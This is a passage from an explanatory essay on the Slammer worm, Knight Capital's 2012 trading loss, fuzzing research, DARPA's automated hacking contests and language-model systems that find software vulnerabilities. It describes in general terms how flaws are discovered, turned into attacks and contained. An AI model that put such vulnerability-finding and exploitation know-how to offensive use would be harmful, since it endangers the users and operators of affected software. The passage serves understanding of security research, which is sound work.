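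The traffic disrupted banks, airlines and emergency services. Almost 13,000 Bank of America cash machines could not process transactions for most of Saturday, Out-Law reported, and Continental Airlines canceled and delayed flights after its ticketing and check-in systems failed. Internet providers in South Korea suspended service. In Bellevue, Washington, the 911 center's data-entry terminals stopped working, and staff went back to pen and paper. CBS News' *Internet Worm's Potential Is Scary* quoted the technology analyst Larry Magid as saying that nobody had died as far as anyone knew.

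A few infected machines could cut off a site's connection. John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University in Chicago, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful were enough to fill the university's entire internet link.

Slammer disrupted cash machines, flights and emergency calls because they shared networks with database servers, though nothing in its code referred to them. A map of which services depended on which networks would have been much more useful for predicting the damage than the worm's "aims".

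### Knight Capital's order router

On August 1, 2012, a program at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Unlike Slammer, which tried different addresses, the program did not search for anything. The most detailed account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

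Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems was an order router called SMARS. The router received a customer's order, known as a parent order, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten child orders of 100 shares each.

The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The new code would replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that controls which code the router runs. The flag had once switched on Power Peg and was now supposed to switch on the new code.

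Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares bought or sold for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move left Power Peg with no way to stop sending child orders, but this caused no trouble for seven years because nobody was using it.

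Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

When the flagged orders arrived on the morning of August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not send that information to the router.

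The faulty code processed 212 parent orders. The router turned these into millions of child orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. That is about 1,500 trades a second, and nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that shares in one small company, Wizzard Software, rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before. Popper (2012) calculated in the *New York Times* that Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute. The loss came to more than $2 million for every customer order involved.

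People at Knight had several chances to prevent or limit this. From about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

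The technology team suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse, because those servers still had the old Power Peg code and also began sending orders without end.

Slammer sent its packets to many addresses, and a few of them reached vulnerable machines. Knight's router had no candidates and no test for choosing among them. It repeated one action that it had permission to perform, placing orders on a stock exchange with the firm's money. Speed and access account for nearly all of the loss. At one order a minute, the same fault would have produced 45 unwanted orders before Knight stopped it.

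More goal-directedness would have helped at Knight. A system with the goal of filling an order for 1,000 shares would have had to track how many it had bought, and it would have stopped at 1,000. The router had lost that count. LeCun's complaint that today's agents cannot predict the results of their actions describes this fault well.

### The objection that people supplied the intelligence

A skeptic can reply that the threat from Slammer depended on human intelligence. People found the flaw and wrote the worm, so the episode is evidence of what capable people can do with a network. On this view, the worm was a weapon, and like a bullet it could do harm without being intelligent itself.

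David Litchfield, a British security researcher, found the flaw that the Slammer worm later used in May 2002, while testing a bank's defenses in Frankfurt. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, he describes starting with a short program meant to send a test server every possible one-byte message. The server crashed after only a few. He then studied the code to learn why and found several flaws, including the one Slammer used. His discovery combined blind trial, of the kind that fuzzers now carry out on a huge scale, with an expert's interpretation of the results.

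Litchfield told Microsoft about the flaw, waited for the fix, and then published sample code with a warning that someone might build a worm on it. Whoever wrote Slammer used that code as a template, though Litchfield thought the author could have managed without it. *Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* (Fisher, 2003) quotes a mailing-list post in which he wrote that his code had probably saved "around 20 minutes or so". Moore and colleagues judged the author's skill decent but unremarkable. Nobody has identified the author, and the worm's code contains no clue to a motive. Litchfield later noticed two programming styles in it and suspected two authors.

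All of that work was over before the worm sent its first packet. From then on, the program needed a source of varied numbers, a network connection and unpatched machines. It could not receive instructions, so its author could not have steered it toward a target or called it off.

In the two outbreaks of Code Red, the difference in the worm's speed came from the number of vulnerable machines. The corrected worm spread on July 19, 2001, shut itself off at midnight by design, and spread again on August 1. Its code had not changed, so whatever intelligence its author had put into it was the same both times. Staniford and colleagues found that K, the initial rate of spread, was about 1.8 per hour in July and only about 0.7 in August. They concluded that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable machines in the eleven days between.

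The objection is right that Slammer depended on Litchfield, or someone else, first discovering the vulnerability. Without that discovery, p would have been zero and every packet would have failed. Slammer could use a way in but not find one, so it is not evidence that a program without intelligence can create its own access. The worm's author is still to blame for the damage, whatever the program lacked.

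But the skeptical argument was about what the system itself needs. Anyone who traces the intelligence back to the author concedes that the running program did not need any. A bullet is also a poor comparison because it does not copy itself. Slammer spread from one machine to tens of thousands with no further human effort, and each copy's behavior depended on random numbers that nobody had chosen.

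The objection that people supplied the intelligence is harder to apply to Knight Capital. People wrote the router, but no one designed it to buy shares without limit. Its programmers had included a counter to stop it at the right number, and later programmers disabled the counter by accident. If the objection still covers this case, it means only that people built the machine, which is true of every AI system and so doesn't help distinguish the safe ones from the dangerous ones.

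### How each episode ended

Moore and colleagues called Slammer an ideal case for filtering because all its packets had the same length and went to the same port, a number that tells a computer which program should receive a message. Within an hour, many sites had set their routers to discard packets for that port. By then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so the filters relieved the congestion but saved few servers. Weaver and colleagues wrote that a substantial response began after two to three hours and "only stopped side-effects".

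The infected machines kept sending packets into the filters at full speed. Slammer did not switch to another port, another flaw or a slower pace that might have escaped notice.

Slammer reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio through a connection that bypassed its owner's firewall, the barrier between the company's network and the internet. The firewall already blocked the port that Slammer used, but a consultant had connected a private line to the network behind it, and the consultant's own server was infected. Slammer's randomly addressed packets came down that line as they went everywhere else, without the worm having to find a way around the firewall. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003), reported that the plant lost its safety display for almost five hours and its process computer for more than six, though its control and protection systems kept working. To an operator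 watching the displays fail, the worm would have looked the same as a determined intruder. The difference showed in the repair, because the worm lived only in a machine's working memory and shutting the server down removed it. Staff then installed Microsoft's fix, and the worm did not return.

Litchfield wrote that the fix was completely effective against reinfection. He guessed that nine in ten SQL servers lacked it before the outbreak and only one in ten lacked it afterward. A few forgotten machines kept the worm going for years. On March 8, 2011, the security company Kaspersky saw packets from 711 infected computers. Four days later the number had fallen to 296, and *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011), on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, could not explain the drop. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, still counted about 50 addresses a day scanning for the flaw, compared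 with 20,000 to 30,000 in 2003 and 2004. Kristoff monitored some 300 systems for several weeks around the worm's twentieth anniversary and received no Slammer packets.

A worm with more ways to spread would have been harder to remove, because closing one route would have left the others open. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, had at least five, including e-mail, shared folders and infected web pages, and it kept spreading for months. But Nimda's author had fixed the list in advance, and the worm could not add new routes when defenders closed those. Moore and colleagues described how Slammer could have stayed unnoticed on more than 75,000 machines, ready to do harm later, if it had stopped sending after ten minutes. Instead it kept sending and was noticed, because it had no way to detect that it had already succeeded.

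Knight's episode ended as soon as the firm stopped the router from sending orders. The router did not look for another connection to the exchange. The next day Knight Capital (2012) announced that it had removed the software and sold the entire unwanted position at a loss of about $440 million, which it later revised to $461.1 million. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight had merged with a rival, Getco, that July.

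Neither program could get around a block, but someone still had to be able to impose one without causing too much disruption. Slammer used a port that carried little traffic anybody needed, so filtering it disrupted almost nothing. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if the worm had used the port for web pages, or the one for looking up website names, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm did. Knight's staff faced a similar problem because the router that was losing money also handled customers' genuine orders. They had no instructions on when to disconnect it, and they tried to repair it while it was still trading.

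## Fuzzers: finding security flaws by mass trial

A fuzzer can find security flaws, which Slammer could not do, but it does not exploit them. It feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and saves the ones that make the program fail. Some of those failures come from flaws that an attacker could use. Finding the flaw was the part of the Slammer episode that most clearly took a skilled person, so it matters how much of that work mass trial can do.

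### Random characters and Unix utilities

In the late 1980s, Barton Miller was working from home over a dial-up line during a storm, and the rain caused noise that added stray characters to his commands. He expected the noise but was surprised that it crashed standard programs. He made the problem a project for his graduate class in the fall of 1988, according to his project page at the University of Wisconsin.

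In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) describe a program they wrote called fuzz, which produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters. They fed these streams to 88 utilities, the standard programs that came with the Unix operating system, including text editors, compilers and the mail program. A utility failed the test only if it crashed or hung, meaning it ran without end. They did not check whether its output was correct.

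On the six versions of Unix that were tested widely, between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed. Commercial testing had not helped much. IBM had put its AIX version through product testing before release, and 12 of the 49 utilities tried on it still failed. In one case the random characters crashed the whole operating system.

One of the most common mistakes was storing input without checking that it fit. The utility tsort, for example, set aside room for two words of about 50 characters each but accepted words of any length. Text that runs past the end of its space overwrites whatever is next to it in memory, and someone who chooses the text carefully can sometimes make the computer run it as a program. The Internet worm of 1988 had entered machines through a library routine with this weakness. The random characters crashed two network utilities, ftp and telnet, through the same routine.

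The fuzz program had no information about the utilities it tested and did not use the results of one stream to generate the next. It succeeded because the flaws were common and hardly anyone had looked for them this way. Such flaws were still around in 2018, when the security company Trail of Bits used the original tools to find bugs in then-current versions of Ubuntu Linux (*Fuzzing Like It's 1989*).

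### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. A program that reads images will reject a file of random characters at the first check, so most of its code never runs. Modern fuzzers get past this by keeping inputs that partly succeed.

To do so, a fuzzer needs some way to recognize a partial success. A program consists of blocks of instructions, and the input determines which block runs after which. Before the test begins, the fuzzer's tools insert small markers into the program that record every jump from one block to another. The record for one input is its coverage. The fuzzer then works in a loop:

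1. A person supplies one or more starting inputs, called seeds.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and mutates it, for example by changing a few bytes or joining parts of two inputs.
3. It runs the program on the result and reads the markers.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for someone to examine.
5. If the input caused a jump that no earlier input had caused, the fuzzer adds it to the collection.
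6. It returns to step 2.

This is a form of evolutionary search in which inputs score well by reaching new code. The loop adds new finds to the earlier ones instead of replacing them, as AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains, so the collection can grow to cover features of a file format that could never appear together in one file.

Many errors do not cause a crash immediately. A program can write past the end of its allotted memory and keep running. Developers therefore often build extra checks, called sanitizers, into the program they are testing. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2020) describes these as assertions that expose bugs while the program runs.

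### JPEGs from the word "hello"

Michal Zalewski wrote AFL, one of the best-known coverage-guided fuzzers. *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (Zalewski, 2014) describes how he used it to test djpeg, a small utility that reads JPEG images, starting with a text file that contained only the word "hello". AFL contained no description of the JPEG format, and Zalewski did not adjust any settings.

djpeg rejected "hello" at once because a JPEG file must begin with the bytes FF and D8. Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried a version whose first byte was FF. djpeg still rejected the file as not being a JPEG, but it ran slightly different code before doing so, so AFL kept the file. AFL then modified that version and soon produced one whose second byte was D8. This time djpeg gave a different error, saying that the file had ended too early and contained no image.

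AFL continued for several hundred generations and several hundred million runs of djpeg, and its test files gradually gained the tables and markers that a JPEG needs. After about six hours on an eight-core computer, it produced its first valid image, a blank gray strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. It then used the strip as a seed and quickly produced many other, more varied images.

Blind guessing would not have produced the image. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess gets three particular bytes right about once in 17 million tries, and four about once in 4.3 billion. Several hundred million guesses would therefore probably get three bytes right but not four, and the image needed dozens of correct changes. AFL could build up those changes gradually because it saved files that triggered a new jump in djpeg's code and made further changes to them.

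The same thing can happen without anyone intending it. Gutmann (2016) was testing his own security software with AFL and had supplied a file of cryptographic keys in one format. He was surprised to find the software running its code for a completely different format. AFL had turned the file into a valid but meaningless set of keys for the encryption program PGP.

AFL's success depended on how djpeg was written. Its programmers had written a separate check for each part of the format, and AFL's markers showed when an input had passed another check, so AFL could build on that input. Software that people want to attack also contains many carefully written checks, one after another.

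A fuzzer can't always reach an input through small improvements, though. Zalewski gives the example of a program that compares part of a file with the password "h4ck3d by p1gZ" in a single step. A guess with 13 of the 14 characters right makes the program take the same branch as a guess with none right, so the fuzzer has no reason to keep the closer guess. There are 256^14, or about 5 × 10^33, ways to fill 14 bytes, and trying them all at a billion a second would take more than 10^17 years. For similar reasons, Zalewski expected AFL to have much less luck generating PNG images from scratch. Some later fuzzers can record the values that a program compares and copy the right answer into the next input. This solves the password problem mainly by getting more information from each run, rather than by doing more runs.

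### OSS-Fuzz and the flaws it missed

The largest public test of fuzzing is OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016 for open-source software. By default, it rebuilds each project once a day, fuzzes it on many machines, and reruns the inputs that caused earlier crashes to check that the fixes still work. *Raise or Check?*, a study of the service, counted 1,320 projects in August 2025.

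According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could use) and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. The page still listed those totals in the fall of 2026. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts the rate of false alarms among the reports near zero, which makes sense because each report comes with an input that makes the program fail.

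Even with totals like these, OSS-Fuzz can miss serious flaws in a program it has tested for years. One example is GStreamer, which handles video and audio on many Linux desktops, where opening a folder can make it read the files inside to produce thumbnails. In December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years, a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it, several of them high-risk.

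GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains how fuzzing missed the flaws in GStreamer. A fuzzer reaches a large library through harnesses, short programs that someone has to write to pass its inputs to part of the code. GStreamer had two harnesses, which reached about 19% of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL had 139. Even in seven years of tries, the fuzzer had no chance of finding a flaw in code that neither GStreamer harness could reach.

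A fuzzer can also run flawed code many times without triggering the flaw. In another of GitHub's examples, a fuzzer ran one function of a web server 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by zero if a number in the request is 4,312, and none of the inputs contained that number. Since the fuzzer had already covered the function, nothing directed it to try other values there.

Fuzzers cannot find some flaws because of the limits that keep them fast. AFL limits its inputs to about a megabyte, but one flaw in libxml2, a library for reading XML files, requires an input larger than two gigabytes. Fuzzers also stop each run after a few thousandths of a second, and triggering one flaw in the PDF library Poppler took 12 hours. Allowing 12 hours for every run would catch it, but the fuzzer could then make only two tries a day.

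### The exponential cost of new flaws

If a fuzzer can reach all the code but has stopped finding anything, an obvious response is to use more machines. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much that would help.

The researchers ran two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Of these programs, 263 came from OSS-Fuzz. Another 25 came from a standard set in which each program contains at least one known vulnerability, so the researchers could count how many flaws a run had found. They tested those programs for up to six hours and repeated each test 20 times.

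The researchers simulated thousands of machines by treating extra machines as extra speed, so a six-hour run on one machine stood in for 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines lose no time coordinating and share every useful input immediately. Real machines would do worse, so the method overstates the benefit of adding machines.

Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. On the set with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would take less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. This result is largely built into the method, since the researchers calculated the times for 512 machines by dividing the measured times by 512.

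The result for new flaws is more informative because it depends on how far apart in time the discoveries came. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of flaws, a pattern that accounted for more than 97% of the variation in the number of flaws found. If one more flaw takes twice as many machines, two more take four times as many, and ten more take 1,024 times as many.

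Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example based on the 25,000 machines that Google was using. Suppose Google has stopped finding flaws, moves to 2.5 million machines for a month, and finds and fixes five critical flaws. An attacker using the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

The explanation uses the earlier formula for repeated tries. Let p_i be the chance that a single input triggers flaw number i. After n inputs, the expected number of flaws found is the sum of the chances of having found each one:

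S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n].

The chance of having found a given flaw is close to zero while n is much smaller than 1/p_i, and close to one when n is much larger. How quickly the total grows therefore depends on how the flaws' probabilities are spread out. If one input in 1,000 triggers a program's easiest flaw, one in 10,000 the next, one in 100,000 the next, and so on, then 10,000 inputs find 1.7 flaws on average, 100,000 find 2.7, a million find 3.7 and ten million find 4.7. Each additional flaw takes ten times as many inputs because it is ten times as rare.

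If all the flaws were equally rare, the number of machines needed would not rise like this, and ten times as many machines could find most of the flaws at once. Böhme and Falk therefore call their result an empirical law. It holds where a program has a few very common flaws and many very rare ones, and their data fit that description.

The fit was not perfect. When the researchers tested libxml2 with AFL, code coverage rose unexpectedly after a slow period. They let the test run for three months, and coverage followed one straight line and then a second. In Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. A program can have a lot of code behind a check that is hard to pass, or it can have no more code that the fuzzer is able to reach.

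They also found that adding machines helped much less when the machines did not share their finds. Thirty-two coverage-guided fuzzers, each with its own collection, scaled little better than 32 fuzzers that ignored coverage.

### How far breadth can go

The arithmetic of repeated tries showed that a fast novice could match a slow expert when both are looking for the same flaw. Matching the expert gets harder as people find and fix the easy flaws, because the remaining ones are rarer and the novice has to multiply their tries again for each one. So whether trying many things fast is enough depends on who has already searched the program. It was enough for Unix utilities in 1988, but finding anything with the same methods in a program that Google has fuzzed properly for years takes a very large number of tries.

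An attacker still has some advantages, even though the resources needed to find more flaws grow exponentially. One flaw may be enough, and the attacker can choose which program to target. Böhme and Falk note that most vulnerabilities in software nobody has fuzzed take relatively few resources to find. GStreamer was on OSS-Fuzz's list, but most of its code had still not been fuzzed.

Faster trials and better guesses could both ease the limit. In the formula, making every p_i ten times larger has nearly the same effect as running ten times as many inputs. One way to speed up trials is to save a copy of the program in an interesting state and start each test from there, without repeating the earlier steps. But halving the time per trial only doubles the number of trials that can be run in the same period, and finding the next flaw may require doubling it again.

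Better guesses can help much more than cheaper computing. Someone who learns the password in Zalewski's example improves the odds from 1 in 5 × 10^33 to certainty, which no drop in the price of computing will ever do. Less complete knowledge also helps. A fuzzer that follows a language's grammar doesn't waste tries on inputs that the first check will reject. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the researchers who responded to Böhme and Falk's result, pointed out that such a fuzzer covers more code with a fraction of the computing.

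Google got a similar improvement by having a language model write harnesses. The new harnesses covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects, SC Media reported, and fuzzing through them found 26 vulnerabilities that Google said it could not have found otherwise. One was in OpenSSL, where existing harnesses had missed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reported that it had been there for two decades, and The Hacker News (2024) reported that it was of medium severity. The model wrote a harness that let the fuzzer reach this flaw, and the fuzzer found it by ordinary mass trial, without the model having spotted it in the code.

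A new method can also have its own supply of easy flaws. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, by AISLE, a company that sells AI bug-finding, argues that every advance exposes flaws that were previously out of reach. AISLE has an interest in saying so, but a comparison at Google supports the general idea. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) counted the vulnerabilities found in Chrome's JavaScript engine over six months. A specialized fuzzer found 37 and a language-model system found 45, with only partial overlap.

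Skeptics are partly right. Where broad search stopped finding new flaws, progress came from something that resembles understanding, whether a person's knowledge of a grammar or a language model's ability to write a useful harness. This supports the view that capable systems need knowledge of what they are dealing with, but not the premise that they need aims of their own, since an improved fuzzer has no more of an aim than the old one did.

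### From a crash to an attack

The user of a fuzzer chooses the program to test and prepares the starting files, following instructions like those in the AFL manual. The fuzzer produces a file that makes the program fail, but it does not build an attack or use anything it finds.

Using a failure can take much more than finding it, as a small example from Miller and colleagues shows. Their random search found the string "!o%8f", which crashed one version of csh, a program that interprets users' commands. They read the code and found that csh was putting the string into an error message, and that the printing routine then treated "%8f" as an instruction to print a number in a space eight characters wide. Knowing this, they wrote a string that asked for a width of 888,888,888 characters. It worked on many more systems, making most versions of csh print blanks with no apparent end.

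Taking over a machine is usually harder than making it hang. An attacker must work out which part of memory the input overwrites, choose contents that make the computer do something useful to the attacker, get past the system's defenses, and deliver the file to a victim. Coverage helps little with these steps. The fuzzer has no score that ranks a crash one step from giving control of the machine above a crash that could never do so, and it saves both in the same way.

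In one case from GitHub's account, one person found the flaw and another wrote the attack. The standard document viewers on Ubuntu relied on DjVuLibre, a library that handles an old format for scanned pages. OSS-Fuzz had been testing Poppler, which those viewers use for PDFs, but the build left out DjVuLibre. The GitHub researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and his colleague Kevin Backhouse then developed an attack that compromised a computer when its user opened a malicious file. The work behind Slammer was similarly divided, since its author built on Litchfield's sample code.

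A fuzzer is not dangerous in its normal setting. It runs a copy of the target on the tester's machine and starts another copy when that one crashes. This safety comes mostly from the fuzzer's limited access, which a careless user could expand. Zalewski reported that AFL will write valid scripts if someone points it at bash, which interprets commands. If bash runs those scripts with permission to alter real files, some of them may do so. A fuzzer connected to a live server could shut it down with the first crash it found, and customers would lose the service even if the crash was useless to an attacker. The phone line noise in Miller's story had no aim, and it crashed programs that a person was trying to use.

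These would be accidents of the smallest size, because a fuzzer would not spread an intrusion from one machine to the next or look for another way in after someone disconnected it.

The file becomes useful once someone has it. A defender uses it to locate the mistake, and an attacker may use it as the start of an attack. The computing needed to find new flaws grows exponentially, which favors whoever searches first. If the defender has already run a fuzzer on thousands of machines and fixed what it found, an attacker with the same fuzzer and a similar budget will find little. An attacker who goes first will find the easy flaws still there. Even when the defender goes first, the repair protects only people who install it, as the owners of unpatched SQL servers discovered in 2003.

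A person won't always have to take the step from finding a flaw to using it. The fuzzer stops at a crash because its program ends there, but people can connect other programs to it. OSS-Fuzz used to report a flaw and leave the repair to the project's developers. As Kilian and Ingram describe, in July 2026 Google began passing OSS-Fuzz's findings to an AI agent that looks for the cause and writes a patch, with Google engineers reviewing the patches during the trial period. An attacker could connect a fuzzer to a program that writes attacks without changing the fuzzer.

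## Machines that find flaws and act on them

On August 4, 2016, seven computer systems in Las Vegas spent the day finding flaws in one another's software, exploiting them and repairing their own copies. Their builders watched but could not intervene. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest as the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, for which more than 100 teams had tried to qualify.

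### Seven machines on a closed network

Each machine received the same programs, which people had written for the event with hidden flaws in them. The programs came compiled, without their human-readable source code. According to the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, the final lasted nine hours and 12 minutes. Its 96 rounds used 82 sets of programs, usually about 15 at a time.

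A machine could replace any of its programs with a repaired version and attack its opponents' copies. To score, an attack had to either make the program fail in a precisely controlled way, which represented taking over a computer, or extract secret data, which represented theft. A crash alone did not score, so the machines had to turn a crash into an attack, a step that a fuzzer does not perform.

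Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, describe the scoring they designed. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair slowed the program or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no opponent's attack succeeded in that round and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the proportion of the six opponents that the machine's attack beat. A machine whose program worked fully and withstood every attack, and whose own attack beat three opponents, earned 100 × 1 × 2 × 1.5, or 300 points. Installing a repair took the program out of service for a round, so the program scored nothing in that round. Opponents could also download the repaired version to look for remaining flaws.

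### How Mayhem worked

Mayhem won with 270,042 points. ForAllSecure, a small company led by Carnegie Mellon University professor David Brumley, built it. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown, like x in algebra. Symbolic execution follows the program's instructions and records, at each branch, the condition x must meet for the program to go each way. It then solves for an input that meets all the conditions along a chosen route. This method is well suited to finding the web-server flaw that appeared only when a number was 4,312, because the condition for dividing by zero is an equation with one solution.

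The drawback of symbolic execution is that the number of routes through a program can double at every branch, so forty branches in a row allow about a trillion. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), Team Shellphish, whose machine came third, explain that symbolic execution gets past difficult checks but copes badly with large programs, while fuzzing copes well with large programs but gets stuck at difficult checks. Shellphish and the team behind Mayhem therefore ran the two together. Brumley (2018) reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. The fuzzer often found a flaw by starting from an input that symbolic execution had used to reach a promising part of the code.

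Mayhem also had to decide when a repair was worth installing. Suppose a program will stay in play for R more rounds, and opponents would break into the unrepaired version in a proportion q of them. Leaving aside the points for attacking, and counting in hundreds, the unrepaired program earns (2 − q)R. A perfect repair earns 2(R − 1), because of the lost round. Repairing is better only if

2(R − 1) > (2 − q)R, or q > 2/R.

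With ten rounds left, the machine should install the repair only if it expects opponents to succeed in more than a fifth of them. The threshold is higher if the repair slows the program down. In Brumley's example, if a repair added more than 5% overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original running unless someone seemed to be attacking it.

Restraint was a good policy in this contest, because competitors proved only 20 of the 82 sets vulnerable. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated from the round-by-round data that a machine that did nothing would have scored about 258,500 points and come third, winning $750,000. Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, because it was taking too long to receive data, and still won. The estimate for the idle machine may be too high, since some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked on its unrepaired ones,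 but the machines were clearly not very good yet.

### What the machines lacked and what confined them

These systems looked only for the kinds of flaw that people had programmed them to look for, so they were not generally intelligent. One team gave its repaired programs a decoy flaw that could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several opposing machines still wrote attacks for it. When another machine had no working attack, it guessed at the secret data at random, and one guess was right. Mayhem played against the best human teams later that week and came last of 15, though it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

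The machines in Las Vegas found flaws, wrote and launched attacks, and repaired their own programs without help. Communications of the ACM reported that one machine found a version of a mail-server flaw so difficult that researchers had published papers on why programs couldn't find it. DARPA had based another of the challenges on the Slammer worm, which, unlike the machines, did not write its own attacks.

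Mayhem could also do this with ordinary software. Brumley's group ran it on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and it found 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of them, it produced an attack that would let someone run commands on the machine. That is fewer than one bug in 50, but people did not have to pick out the exploitable ones.

DARPA confined the contest by restricting what the machines could reach. An air gap separated them from every outside network, and data could cross it only on Blu-ray discs moved by a robot. The machines could not attack each other directly, but submitted their attacks to the organizers, who ran them. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system built for the contest with only seven basic operations and no file storage, so an attack written for it would have been of little use against an office computer.

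The organizers also limited how many attacks a machine could launch in a round, to stop it from flooding its opponents with traffic. One team found another way to slow its opponents, using attacks that kept the other machine's processor busy after they had scored. The rules had a loophole, as Ofria's tests did, but here a person had found it, and the air gap kept the effects inside the room.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

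DARPA's next such contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, held its final in August 2025. It used real open-source software instead of the "contrived computer architecture" of 2016, as *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, calls it. The organizers planted 63 flaws in the software, and seven systems had about 143 hours to find and repair them without human help. The systems had to do less on the attacking side than in 2016, since an input that made the program fail was enough to prove a flaw, and repairs earned the most points.

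Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Repairs took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at $152 per completed task. A task could be finding a flaw, repairing it, judging a warning or linking related reports, so finding and repairing one flaw cost more than that.

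The teams spent $359,000 in all. Carney, the program's manager, says in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that only $82,000 of this paid for language models, which answered 1.9 million queries. Most of the rest paid for ordinary computing, including fuzzing.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, ran plain fuzzing on the same 63 flaws under laboratory conditions to see what the language models had added. Fuzzing found 34 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C programs, but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs took more elaborate input. The contest systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, and neither approach found the remaining seven.

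Some of those 22 were in code that ran only if the input followed a complicated format or could be successfully decompressed or otherwise transformed. A language model could read the code, work out what input it required, and write a short script to produce it. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had information on which lines had recently changed, and the model could reason from the change to an input that would cause a failure. Two teams had older fuzzing tools designed to steer testing toward chosen lines, but these found no flaws of this kind that the other teams missed.

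The models supplemented the fuzzers instead of replacing them. Five of the seven teams passed the inputs their models wrote, including failed ones, to fuzzers, which altered them further. The models also made errors in long calculations, and two of the seven flaws that no team found required several steps of encryption or similar scrambling.

### Language models after 2025

Google's Big Sleep, a language-model system for finding flaws, began producing results at about the same time. In 2025 Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep had found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew about and were about to use. The search started from intelligence Google had about the planned attack. Big Sleep then reported 20 new flaws in open-source software, including some in the video library FFmpeg, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty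 new security vulnerabilities in open source*.

In April 2026 Anthropic described a much larger advance with its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains how researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain one. Separate copies of the model then took different files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code, guessed what might go wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again if it was wrong. Another copy reviewed the reports and discarded trivial ones.

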